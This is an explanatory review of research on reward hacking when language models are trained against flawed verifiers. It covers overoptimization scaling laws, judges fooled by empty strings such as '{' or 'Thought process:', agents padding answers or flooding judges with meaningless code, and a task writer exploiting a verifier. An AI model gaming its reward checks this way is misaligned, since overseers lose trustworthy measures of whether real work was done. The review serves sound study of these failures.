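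The theory also does not account for real training taking finite steps from a sample of answers, or for real verifiers rejecting some correct work. The growth condition holds only for the policy's current parameters, because the directions change as the policy learns. Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so the scores alone do not show the shift between them. For this reason, the correction that Moya and colleagues propose uses outside labels from audits.

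### Random errors and errors with a trigger

The judge in the example makes a particular kind of mistake, one that depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce. Mistakes that are random, given whether an answer is right or wrong, have a different effect. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward in that case as:

average reward = FPR + J × correctness, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of correct answers the verifier rejects. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, then J is 0.7 and the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × correctness. With this judge, reward cannot rise while correctness falls. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to group-relative policy optimization and reports that accuracy rises when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and decays when J is negative. A judge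 that accepts a random 20% of wrong answers can therefore be safer than the judge in the worked example, which accepted 3% at the start.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker with deliberately added faults. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but accuracy stopped improving because nearly every rollout earned the full reward (saturation).

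When the trigger word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. "Python" did more damage because the policy adopted a whole way of answering along with the word. The damage also depended on how often the policy used the word at the start and how much more reward the word earned. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

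In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker with the lower error rate did more harm. Its errors were asymmetric around the true answer, and it caused a collapse, while a version with symmetric errors and a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Researchers had often seen too much training on a learned reward model reduce a policy's true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, froze them, and optimised a policy against each one. All the reward models were discriminative.

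Their horizontal axis is the distance d between the trained policy and the initial one. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends downwards. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4, while the frozen model's score keeps rising.

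Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects one. No weights change, yet the gold score again rose and then fell, following R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then fit the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could move further from its starting point before its gold score fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the initial policy only had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy.

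Gao and colleagues explain the curve by separating two effects. If the reward model's score is the true score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, but the true score still rises. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The formula also predicts that training a new reward model on fresh labels at k equally spaced points will increase the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay the same each time. In the illustration above, using four reward models in succession would raise the final score from zero to about 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the intervals became too short.

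### What later work changed

The same formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The greatest gain in true reward grows roughly as:

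√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. This threshold rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

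Aouad and colleagues' experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted almost as well in most settings. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and the researchers leave tests with a policy in training to future work.

The true reward does not always peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

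*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports two of these shapes in tests with short computer programs. In theory, if a verifier's score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, picking the top-scoring candidate gives half the gain of a perfect verifier, so progress slows but does not reverse. In the smallest test, a learned verifier that used only surface features did worse. The true score of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while a verifier that ran the programs reached 0.83. In a much larger space of programs, the true score of the learned verifier's choices levelled off instead of falling. Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a policy with group-relative policy optimization against a frozen learned reward model, whose score climbed while the reward measured by running the code fell by 90%.

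### Answers the verifier was never tested on

Distribution shift is a second possible cause of the same failure. In the worked example, wrong answers that the verifier accepted made up 2% of the initial policy's answers, so a test with a few hundred answers would have found some. But training can also lead the policy to give answers that it almost never gave at the start, and the verifier's accuracy on those is unknown.

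Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, so the model learns to score longer answers higher. At first the policy's answers improve as they get longer. Beyond some length they stop improving, but the score continues to rise.

Stronger policies may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. With the strong model, J is positive only if the judge accepts more than 83% of correct answers. This comparison is between different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that no one has directly measured how often a policy in training begins to produce errors that its verifier will accept.

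Moya and colleagues' theory also omits changes in the questions. In a self-improving system, a new mix of questions could raise the hacked share even if the policy stays the same.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team concludes from its work on coding agents that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy grows more capable. The team argues that reward hacking is inevitable because a verifier can check only an approximation of what people want, and continued optimisation will lead the policy to exploit the difference.

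The Qwen Team's claim is too broad if taken literally. AlphaGo Zero, which Reddy M and Karmakar cite, learned to play Go at a superhuman level with the fixed rules of the game as its verifier. Those rules define success completely, whereas a request for software rarely does. Even a formal proof can miss the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi point out, because a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives. The Qwen Team's claim is much more plausible when the verifier checks less than people want.

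The team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem applies equally to a verifier that its developers retrain every day, so it is no argument for retraining. It also does not rule out a cautious verifier that rejects every program it cannot prove correct, which would accept no incorrect programs but would reject some correct ones.

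A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Under the definition that Moya and colleagues adopt, a reward is hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher reward and the other has the higher correctness, but training may never reach such a pair. The softmax policy with separate parameters had a hackable reward, yet it ended up almost always correct. In their model, hacking occurs only if the hacked share grows fast enough to outweigh the gain from higher acceptance. The theory therefore gives reason to be wary of training against a fixed verifier with systematic errors, but it does not imply that every such run will go wrong.

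The evidence on whether stronger policies exploit a fixed verifier sooner is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Raychev and colleagues used generative judges that reasoned before their verdict, and found that quality, as rated by a larger reference judge, peaked near step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and near step 320 for one half that size. Two smaller policies were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended, at around step 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, the larger policies did better. The two studies also use different measures, distance and training steps, and a larger policy might cover the same distance in fewer steps.

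The experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) could have supported the Qwen Team's claim but did not, at least for small models. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, using two different sets of tests. One was the original set, with about three tests per task, which accepts some wrong programs. The other used about 100 additional tests per task instead. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained the model five times with each set, for 400 steps each time.

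The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better on new tasks, with an estimated upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow, even in a follow-up run twice as long. Two other small models gave similar results. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs from the first model contained real bugs, so overly strict additional tests do not fully explain the small effect. The models already wrote the same faulty programs before training, and training did not make those programs more common.

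The tests were fixed and the programs were short, and Zhang leaves open whether larger models or longer training would change the result. Results are less encouraging for agents with longer tasks. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the verifier and doing the work properly widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

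## What trained policies have exploited in learned judges

Some policies trained on language models' verdicts learned to exploit their judges with overlong web pages, single-phrase answers and messages full of meaningless code. Zhang's small coding models, by contrast, did not learn to exploit their weak tests.

### Agents that exploited their judges

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated smartphone with email, messages, contacts and a calendar. The verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions. A program checks the details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered. A language model decides whether the agent's free text is equivalent to the reference.

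In the search tasks, the agent looks up a fact on the phone, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. Only the final message to the user counts, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the language model judge rates that message. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. In their example, the user asks which contact appears in the most calendar events. The agent says it has counted the events, then writes a long chain of nested template commands and never names anyone. The judge accepted this message, and Froger and colleagues say that such code overwhelmed the judge.

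Froger and colleagues repaired the verifier by adding a second language-model check, which looks at the style of the message and does not depend on the task. In follow-up experiments this check stopped the exploit, and no other exploit appeared. They do not name the policy or report how often the exploit succeeded, so the case shows that an agent can find such a weakness but not how easily.

On 450 hand-labelled sessions, 99% of those the benchmark's verifier accepted were successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged whole sessions by itself. But the sessions came from running various models on the benchmark, so the 99% figure may not hold for a policy that has trained on the verifier's verdicts.

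*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes a similar problem with agents that build web pages. It compares two static judges, which score a page from fixed material such as screenshots and source code, with an interactive judge that tries the page out. Policies trained on the static judges raised their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the policy did better on test tasks.

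For the interactive judge, a planning model first lists clicks, scrolls and form entries to test the page. A program performs them all in a real browser and records what happens, and the judge model then scores frames from the recording against a checklist. The Qwen Team attributes the stable length to basing the reward on what the page does rather than on its code. That is plausible, but the interactive judge also reads the code, which might still have some influence on its scores.

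In one test, the static judge, whose checklists average 26 items per task, ranked eight models much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the judge model). But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Group-relative training relies on such comparisons, so the low agreement matters more for it than the high correlation, which can mislead.

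The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages as training examples for an existing model. The model's score in a human evaluation then rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the model before this extra training, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown.

### Empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a collapsed training run. The judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

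Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Every acceptance is an error, because the strings contain no answer.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
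| Su and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's highest figure came from a blank space given as the answer to high-school mathematics problems. The Qwen judge agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90), so testing it on those would not have revealed the weakness. Su and colleagues' small judge accepted far fewer of the empty answers than its teacher, the Qwen model.

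Newer judges vary in how often they accept strings that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of the problems and almost none of the other test strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings.

To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su and colleagues' training data, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically restate the task without solving any of it, so they labelled them as incorrect answers. They added these examples to the original 160,000 and trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge. It accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and its agreement with people remained high at 0.90. None of the test strings appeared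 among the new examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But the test strings were fixed, and a policy in training might find others that the judge accepts.

Defences that did not retrain the judge were unreliable. Asking for a critique and taking a majority vote over five judgements lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, which left only the response and the reference, worked much better for mathematics. It lowered the larger judge's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to make sense of the answers.

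Huang and colleagues reported the same kind of exploit in 2025. According to Lyu and colleagues, Huang's team found that language-model verifiers recognise more correct answers than fixed rules do, but also accept strings such as "{" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Huang's team also found that a policy can learn to produce these strings instead of solving the problem. Verifiers that gave a verdict without reasoning first, such as xVerify, were far more robust. In Lyu and colleagues' own tests, xVerify accepted each of 14 such strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

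### When the judge is right and the criterion is wrong

A better judge would have rejected a lone "{", but other exploits satisfy a criterion that the judge applies correctly. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies policies that answer open questions from retrieved passages. Their reward is faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. A sentence copied from a passage is certainly supported, so a policy can raise its reward by copying sentences instead of writing its own.

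The usual remedies for copying caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the initial model held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. A direct penalty for copying led the policy to decline most questions. All of these behaviors can protect the score, because an answer with fewer or vaguer claims gives the checker less to reject.

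Every standard method in *Copying Is Not Grounding* raised the faithfulness reward, but two language-model judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the trained policies to the initial model. The paper's own method gives credit for sentences that the policy wrote itself. The judges rated the policy trained this way above the other trained policies, but only about as good as the initial model. These judges may also miss some flaws, although the policies were not trained on their verdicts.

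A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge wrongly ticks an item or because the rubric omits something important. Suppose a rubric for the film question gives points for a running time and a source. If the judge ticks "source" when there is none, a more careful judge would fix this. If the agent cites a real but irrelevant page, even a perfect judge would give the points, and only a change to the rubric would help. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) credit Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) with separating these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of judges as the reference, but a panel can inherit its members' errors. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this by using a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every rollout.

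### Training beside an exact oracle

In this task, a gate is a short list of rules that decides whether an AI agent's tool call may go ahead. The rules use ten features of the call, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data include credentials. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the decision for each one. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reads the rules, the case and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and leaves out the rest.

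A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. There can be several minimal sets for one decision. The true reward combines two quantities:

- Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal set.
- Recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites, calculated for whichever set it covers best.

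true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In one case from late in training, the policy cited eight features, three of which mattered. Precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and recall was 1, giving a true reward of 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave this explanation a perfect 1.00.

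That verifier, the sufficiency proxy, is one of seven that Arunkumar and colleagues made by damaging one part of the exact calculation:

- Outcome only: it checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- Sufficiency: it checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision, with no penalty for extra ones.
- Recall only: it measures recall and ignores precision.
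- Noise: for each feature, it misreads whether the explanation cites it with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- Coarse categories: it cannot distinguish between related features.
- Outdated rules: one rule is missing from its copy of the gate.
- Language-model judge: Claude Haiku lists the features that the explanation cites, and the program calculates the reward from this list.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error on prepared explanations before relating the verifiers to the training results. Selection error is the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations with different true rewards higher, with a tie counted as half an error. A verifier that orders seven of ten pairs correctly, ties on two and reverses one has a selection error of (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2. Zero means the verifier orders every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than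 chance. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

They then trained the policy for 150 steps on each verifier. The exact program also scored every rollout, but its scores were not used in training. The initial policy had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 cases from gates held out of training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

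| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Saturation |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Slight dilution |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
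| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | No harm |

The sufficiency proxy produced clear reward hacking. In the first run, it scored the final policy's explanations at 0.940 while their true reward had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with more features, citing 7.5 on average by the end, up from 6.0. In the second run, the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations also got shorter, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed this exploit, though it would have caught the overlong web pages. Padding also appeared with the recall-only verifier, which scored the final policy at 0.974 when its true reward was 0.692.

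With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision from the start, so nearly every group was saturated. The policy received no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true reward hardly changed.

Noise did as much damage as padding. A verifier with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations. The true reward fell below its initial value, but the noisy verifier's scores fell even faster. Anyone monitoring those scores would have noticed the problem, so this does not count as reward hacking.

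The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations far too low, by more than 0.3 late in training, but policies trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact reward. A missing rule lowered many scores but rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher.

The language-model judge was also harmless, but it only listed the cited features, and the program did the rest. The result comes from a single run and does not show that a judge that grades whole answers would be harmless. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected hacking because, at the start, this judge scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. On the audit's prepared explanations, its scores were slightly too low and its selection error was small. The audit gave the better prediction, but the disagreement shows that whether a judge appears to score too high can depend on the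 texts used to test it.

### What selection error predicts

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward of the policy trained on the exact verifier minus that of the policy trained on the flawed one. In the first set of runs, it roughly followed:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had a training signal, so the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21. The observed damage was 0.20.

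The selection errors for this fit were measured after the runs had finished, so the close match is not a successful forecast. The larger constant for optimistic verifiers also depends on counting only the steps with a training signal. The sufficiency proxy and the 15% noise had nearly the same selection error and did nearly the same total damage, about 0.2, but the sufficiency proxy did it in fewer updates.

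A second set of experiments tested the formula on new runs, with a rewritten training program and two base models. The damage from the sufficiency proxy was positive in all ten comparisons and exceeded two standard errors in seven. Every policy trained on this proxy cited more features than its control. But the damage was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 originally. For the first of these runs, the formula predicted 0.31 and the observed value was 0.08.

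To find the cause of the difference, Arunkumar and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision of the model and that of its trainable part, but none of these explained it. They conclude that the kinds of failure and their order carry over to a new setting, but the constants do not. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger constant, though the ratio between the two constants could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. Selection error therefore seems useful for choosing between verifiers but unreliable for predicting how much harm a given verifier will do.

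In the second set, the damage from the sufficiency proxy was indistinguishable from zero with a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, even after twice as many steps, but was 0.087 with a better-prepared version. The policy apparently needed some competence before padding did measurable harm. In one outcome-only run from the same set, the policy lost as much true reward as with the sufficiency proxy, although its score stayed at the maximum throughout, so the few updates that remain when the score is saturated can still make a policy worse.

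The researchers also tested the padding policy on unseen, real access rules from public software projects. It still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error. The oracle computes the true reward exactly, but the formula is a chosen criterion that tends to favour indiscriminate citation on these rules, so the score did not reveal the exploit.

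### Errors within the policy's reach

A policy can exploit a verifier's error if the error consistently favours a worse answer and the policy produces such answers often enough for training to reinforce them. Padding was easy to reach because the initial policy already cited four to six features, more than it usually needed, and some explanations in each group cited more than others. The noisy verifier had a similar selection error, but its random misreadings did not reliably favour any kind of bad explanation.

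Lyu and colleagues turn the second condition into a number that developers can measure before training. For a given pattern, such as a lone "{", they define:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Their runs had 256 responses per step. Suppose the policy writes "{" in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 rewarded responses per step. If the policy also claims in 4% of responses that its answer is correct, and the judge accepts this 30% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1. The policy should therefore exploit the claim first, even though the judge is twice as likely to accept "{".

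Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven fixed judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs, and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. Six further runs used pairs of patterns chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

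Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in earlier training examples. Without planting, the policy was very unlikely to find them. Only 19 of its 174,760 initial responses fitted any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which weakness a policy exploits first when several are available, but not how often a policy finds one on its own. Zhao and colleagues' policy did find "Thought process:" during ordinary training, perhaps because full solutions often begin that way.

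Exposure also helps to explain why, when Huang and colleagues compared a judge with a more accurate version they had fine-tuned from it, a policy exploited only the more accurate one. Lyu and colleagues found the same tendency. By their measure, the fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers and the original on 93.3%, but the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. With the same starting policies on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

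Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in the problem set, which was either hard or easy for the initial policy. In seven pairs, a pattern spread only on the hard problems, while no pattern spread only on the easy problems in any pair. Successes are rare on hard problems, so an accepted empty answer got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. The two sets also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed. If the effect is general, a self-improving system that looks for harder tasks also increases each accepted error's influence on training.

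An exposure measured at the start of training predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the first pattern to take off had the lower acceptance rate, the other pattern took off later and had replaced it by the end. Once nearly every response contains the first pattern, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so responses with a pattern that the judge accepts more often earn, on average, an above-average reward.

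The same competition between patterns limits how much a repair can help. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that always rejected the previously dominant pattern. Another pattern took off in both, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Froger and colleagues saw no new pattern replace the old one after they added their style check, perhaps because the check covered a broad class of messages rather than one string.

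## How an untrained verifier stalled a self-improving search agent

In the experiments so far, the policy found the verifier's weaknesses, but in a self-improving system the question writer can find them too. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a system where a single language model wrote questions, answered them and judged the answers. When Sun and colleagues skipped training the model as a judge, it learned to write questions so hard that its verdicts on the answers became close to random. Those questions earned high rewards, and the search agent stopped improving. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a frozen verifier, but their description of the method suggests that the verifier's weights may have kept changing.

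### One model in three roles

The method, Agentic Self-Learning (ASL), starts from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each search returns three passages. Sun and colleagues tested it on seven public question sets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA contain general questions, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require the agent to combine several facts.

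| Role | Reads | Writes | Earns a reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task writer | A topic, or an earlier question with its answer | A new question and a reference answer | Mixed verdicts on the policy's answers |
| Policy | A question | An answer | A verdict of "correct" |
| Generative reward model (GRM) | A question and the policy's answer | "Correct" or "wrong" | A verdict that agrees with a stored label |

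All three roles can search before they write. The GRM's prompt does not include the task writer's reference answer, so the GRM has to find the facts itself. In one example from the paper, the policy's answer traced "Pinko Cronkite", a sitcom character's nickname for the newsreader Walter Cronkite, to a Popeye comic strip. The GRM found passages that confirmed the nickname but nothing about Popeye, and concluded "wrong". The verdict was reasonable, but it was based on a lack of evidence, which is the usual result of searching on an obscure question.

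One cycle of training runs as follows:

1. The task writer produces pairs of questions and reference answers. The GRM judges each pair several times, and the program discards the pair unless the average verdict (1 for "correct", 0 for "wrong") exceeds a threshold.
2. The policy answers each remaining question several times, and the GRM judges every answer. The task writer's reward is the entropy of these verdicts, a measure of how evenly they split. The program stores each question, answer and verdict as training data for the GRM.
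3. The GRM trains on the stored examples. It judges each answer again several times and earns a reward whenever its verdict matches the stored one.
4. The policy trains on the remaining questions, with the GRM's verdicts as its reward. If the GRM accepts more than half of the answers to a question, the program marks the question for a harder variant, and otherwise for an easier one. The task writer gets these requests in the next cycle.

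While one role trains, the other two stay fixed. Step 2 ends when the system has collected enough questions. The GRM and the policy each train until their rewards stop improving, so each has plenty of time to adapt to the others' current state.

In later cycles, the prompt instructs the task writer to change a question by one reasoning step. One example starts from baharat, a spice mix, and tavuk göğsü, a Turkish milk pudding made with chicken. The task writer asked for a common ingredient of baharat that the pudding does not usually contain, and gave "mace" as the answer. Its notes also list cloves and black pepper as typical of baharat, and either would fit the question as well as mace. The question is harder than a simple lookup partly because it has several right answers and the task writer recorded only one.

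### The preliminary experiments

Before building the full loop, Sun and colleagues compared three rewards for training a search policy on questions with known answers. The first came from a rule that checked whether the known answer appeared anywhere in the policy's answer. The second came from a fixed GRM, a copy of the initial model that could search. The third came from a GRM that shared the policy's weights, so it changed whenever the policy did.

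The fixed GRM produced a better policy than the rule, and the shared GRM produced the best one, with accuracy still rising. Sun and colleagues plot the accuracies for this and all their other main comparisons but don't state them in the text, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The paper attributes the GRM's advantage over the rule to its tolerance of different wording. The rule can also be too generous, because an answer that lists several candidates passes if any of them is right. One of the paper's sample answers, about a solo artist with a "Beatlesque" style, concludes with George Harrison but also mentions Billy Joel, so the rule would accept it if either name were correct.

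The shared GRM was the best of the three rewards, although it received no training as a judge. But no model was learning to write questions in that experiment.

In a second experiment, with a GRM supplying the reward, accuracy rose as the number of machine-written training questions grew from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 46,000. This gave Sun and colleagues a reason to add a task writer to the loop, since it can produce questions without human labour.

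### The full loop and its baselines

Sun and colleagues compared ASL with three other methods. One of them, Search-R1, trains a search agent on existing questions with known answers, using a rule-based reward. It was the best method early in training, but its test accuracy soon levelled off and then declined. ASL used no human-written training questions, but it improved from cycle to cycle and eventually overtook Search-R1.

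The other two baselines, the self-improving methods Absolute Zero and R-Zero, improved for two cycles and then stalled from the third cycle on. Absolute Zero normally checks answers by running code, which doesn't work for most questions about Wikipedia, and Sun and colleagues do not explain what check they used instead. Its poor result may therefore be due to their adaptation as much as to the method.

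R-Zero judges its task writer by how far the policy agrees with itself. If p is the share of the policy's answers that agree with the most common one, the main part of the reward, as given in *Learning What to Practice*, is:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

If four of eight answers are the same, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If the policy guesses and all eight answers differ, p is 1/8 and the reward is 0.25. R-Zero therefore gives a low reward for a question the policy can only guess at, but a high reward for one with two equally tempting answers. The majority answer also overrides the one the task writer proposed, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out, so a common mistake counts as correct.

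To check that all three of ASL's roles were improving, Sun and colleagues measured each one separately. They had a fixed Search-R1 agent attempt 2,000 new questions from each cycle, and its accuracy generally fell. They take this as evidence that the questions were getting harder. But accuracy would also fall if more questions had wrong reference answers or several correct answers, as in the baharat example.

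The GRM's test paired each evaluation question with its true answer and with a wrong answer written by GPT-4o-mini. The GRM's accuracy rose with every cycle. This improvement is informative because the test uses real labels, but the test covers well-formed questions with known answers. The GRM's errors on the task writer's questions could be quite different. The policy's accuracy on the seven question sets also rose steadily.

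### How the task writer exploited the verifier

To test whether the policy was learning to exploit the GRM, Sun and colleagues removed step 3, the GRM's training, and ran the loop again.

During the first two cycles, the questions became harder and the policy's accuracy improved. Rewards dropped sharply whenever training switched from one role to another, which Sun and colleagues interpret as healthy competition, because each role then faced a stronger opponent. By the third cycle, the task writer was producing questions that were far too difficult or had no answer. These were unlike any questions the GRM could judge reliably, and its verdicts became, in the researchers' words, "effectively random". The random verdicts raised the entropy and therefore the task writer's reward. The policy could learn nothing useful from such questions, and its test accuracy levelled off.

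The formula for entropy shows why random verdicts pay so well. If the GRM accepts a share p of the answers to a question, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

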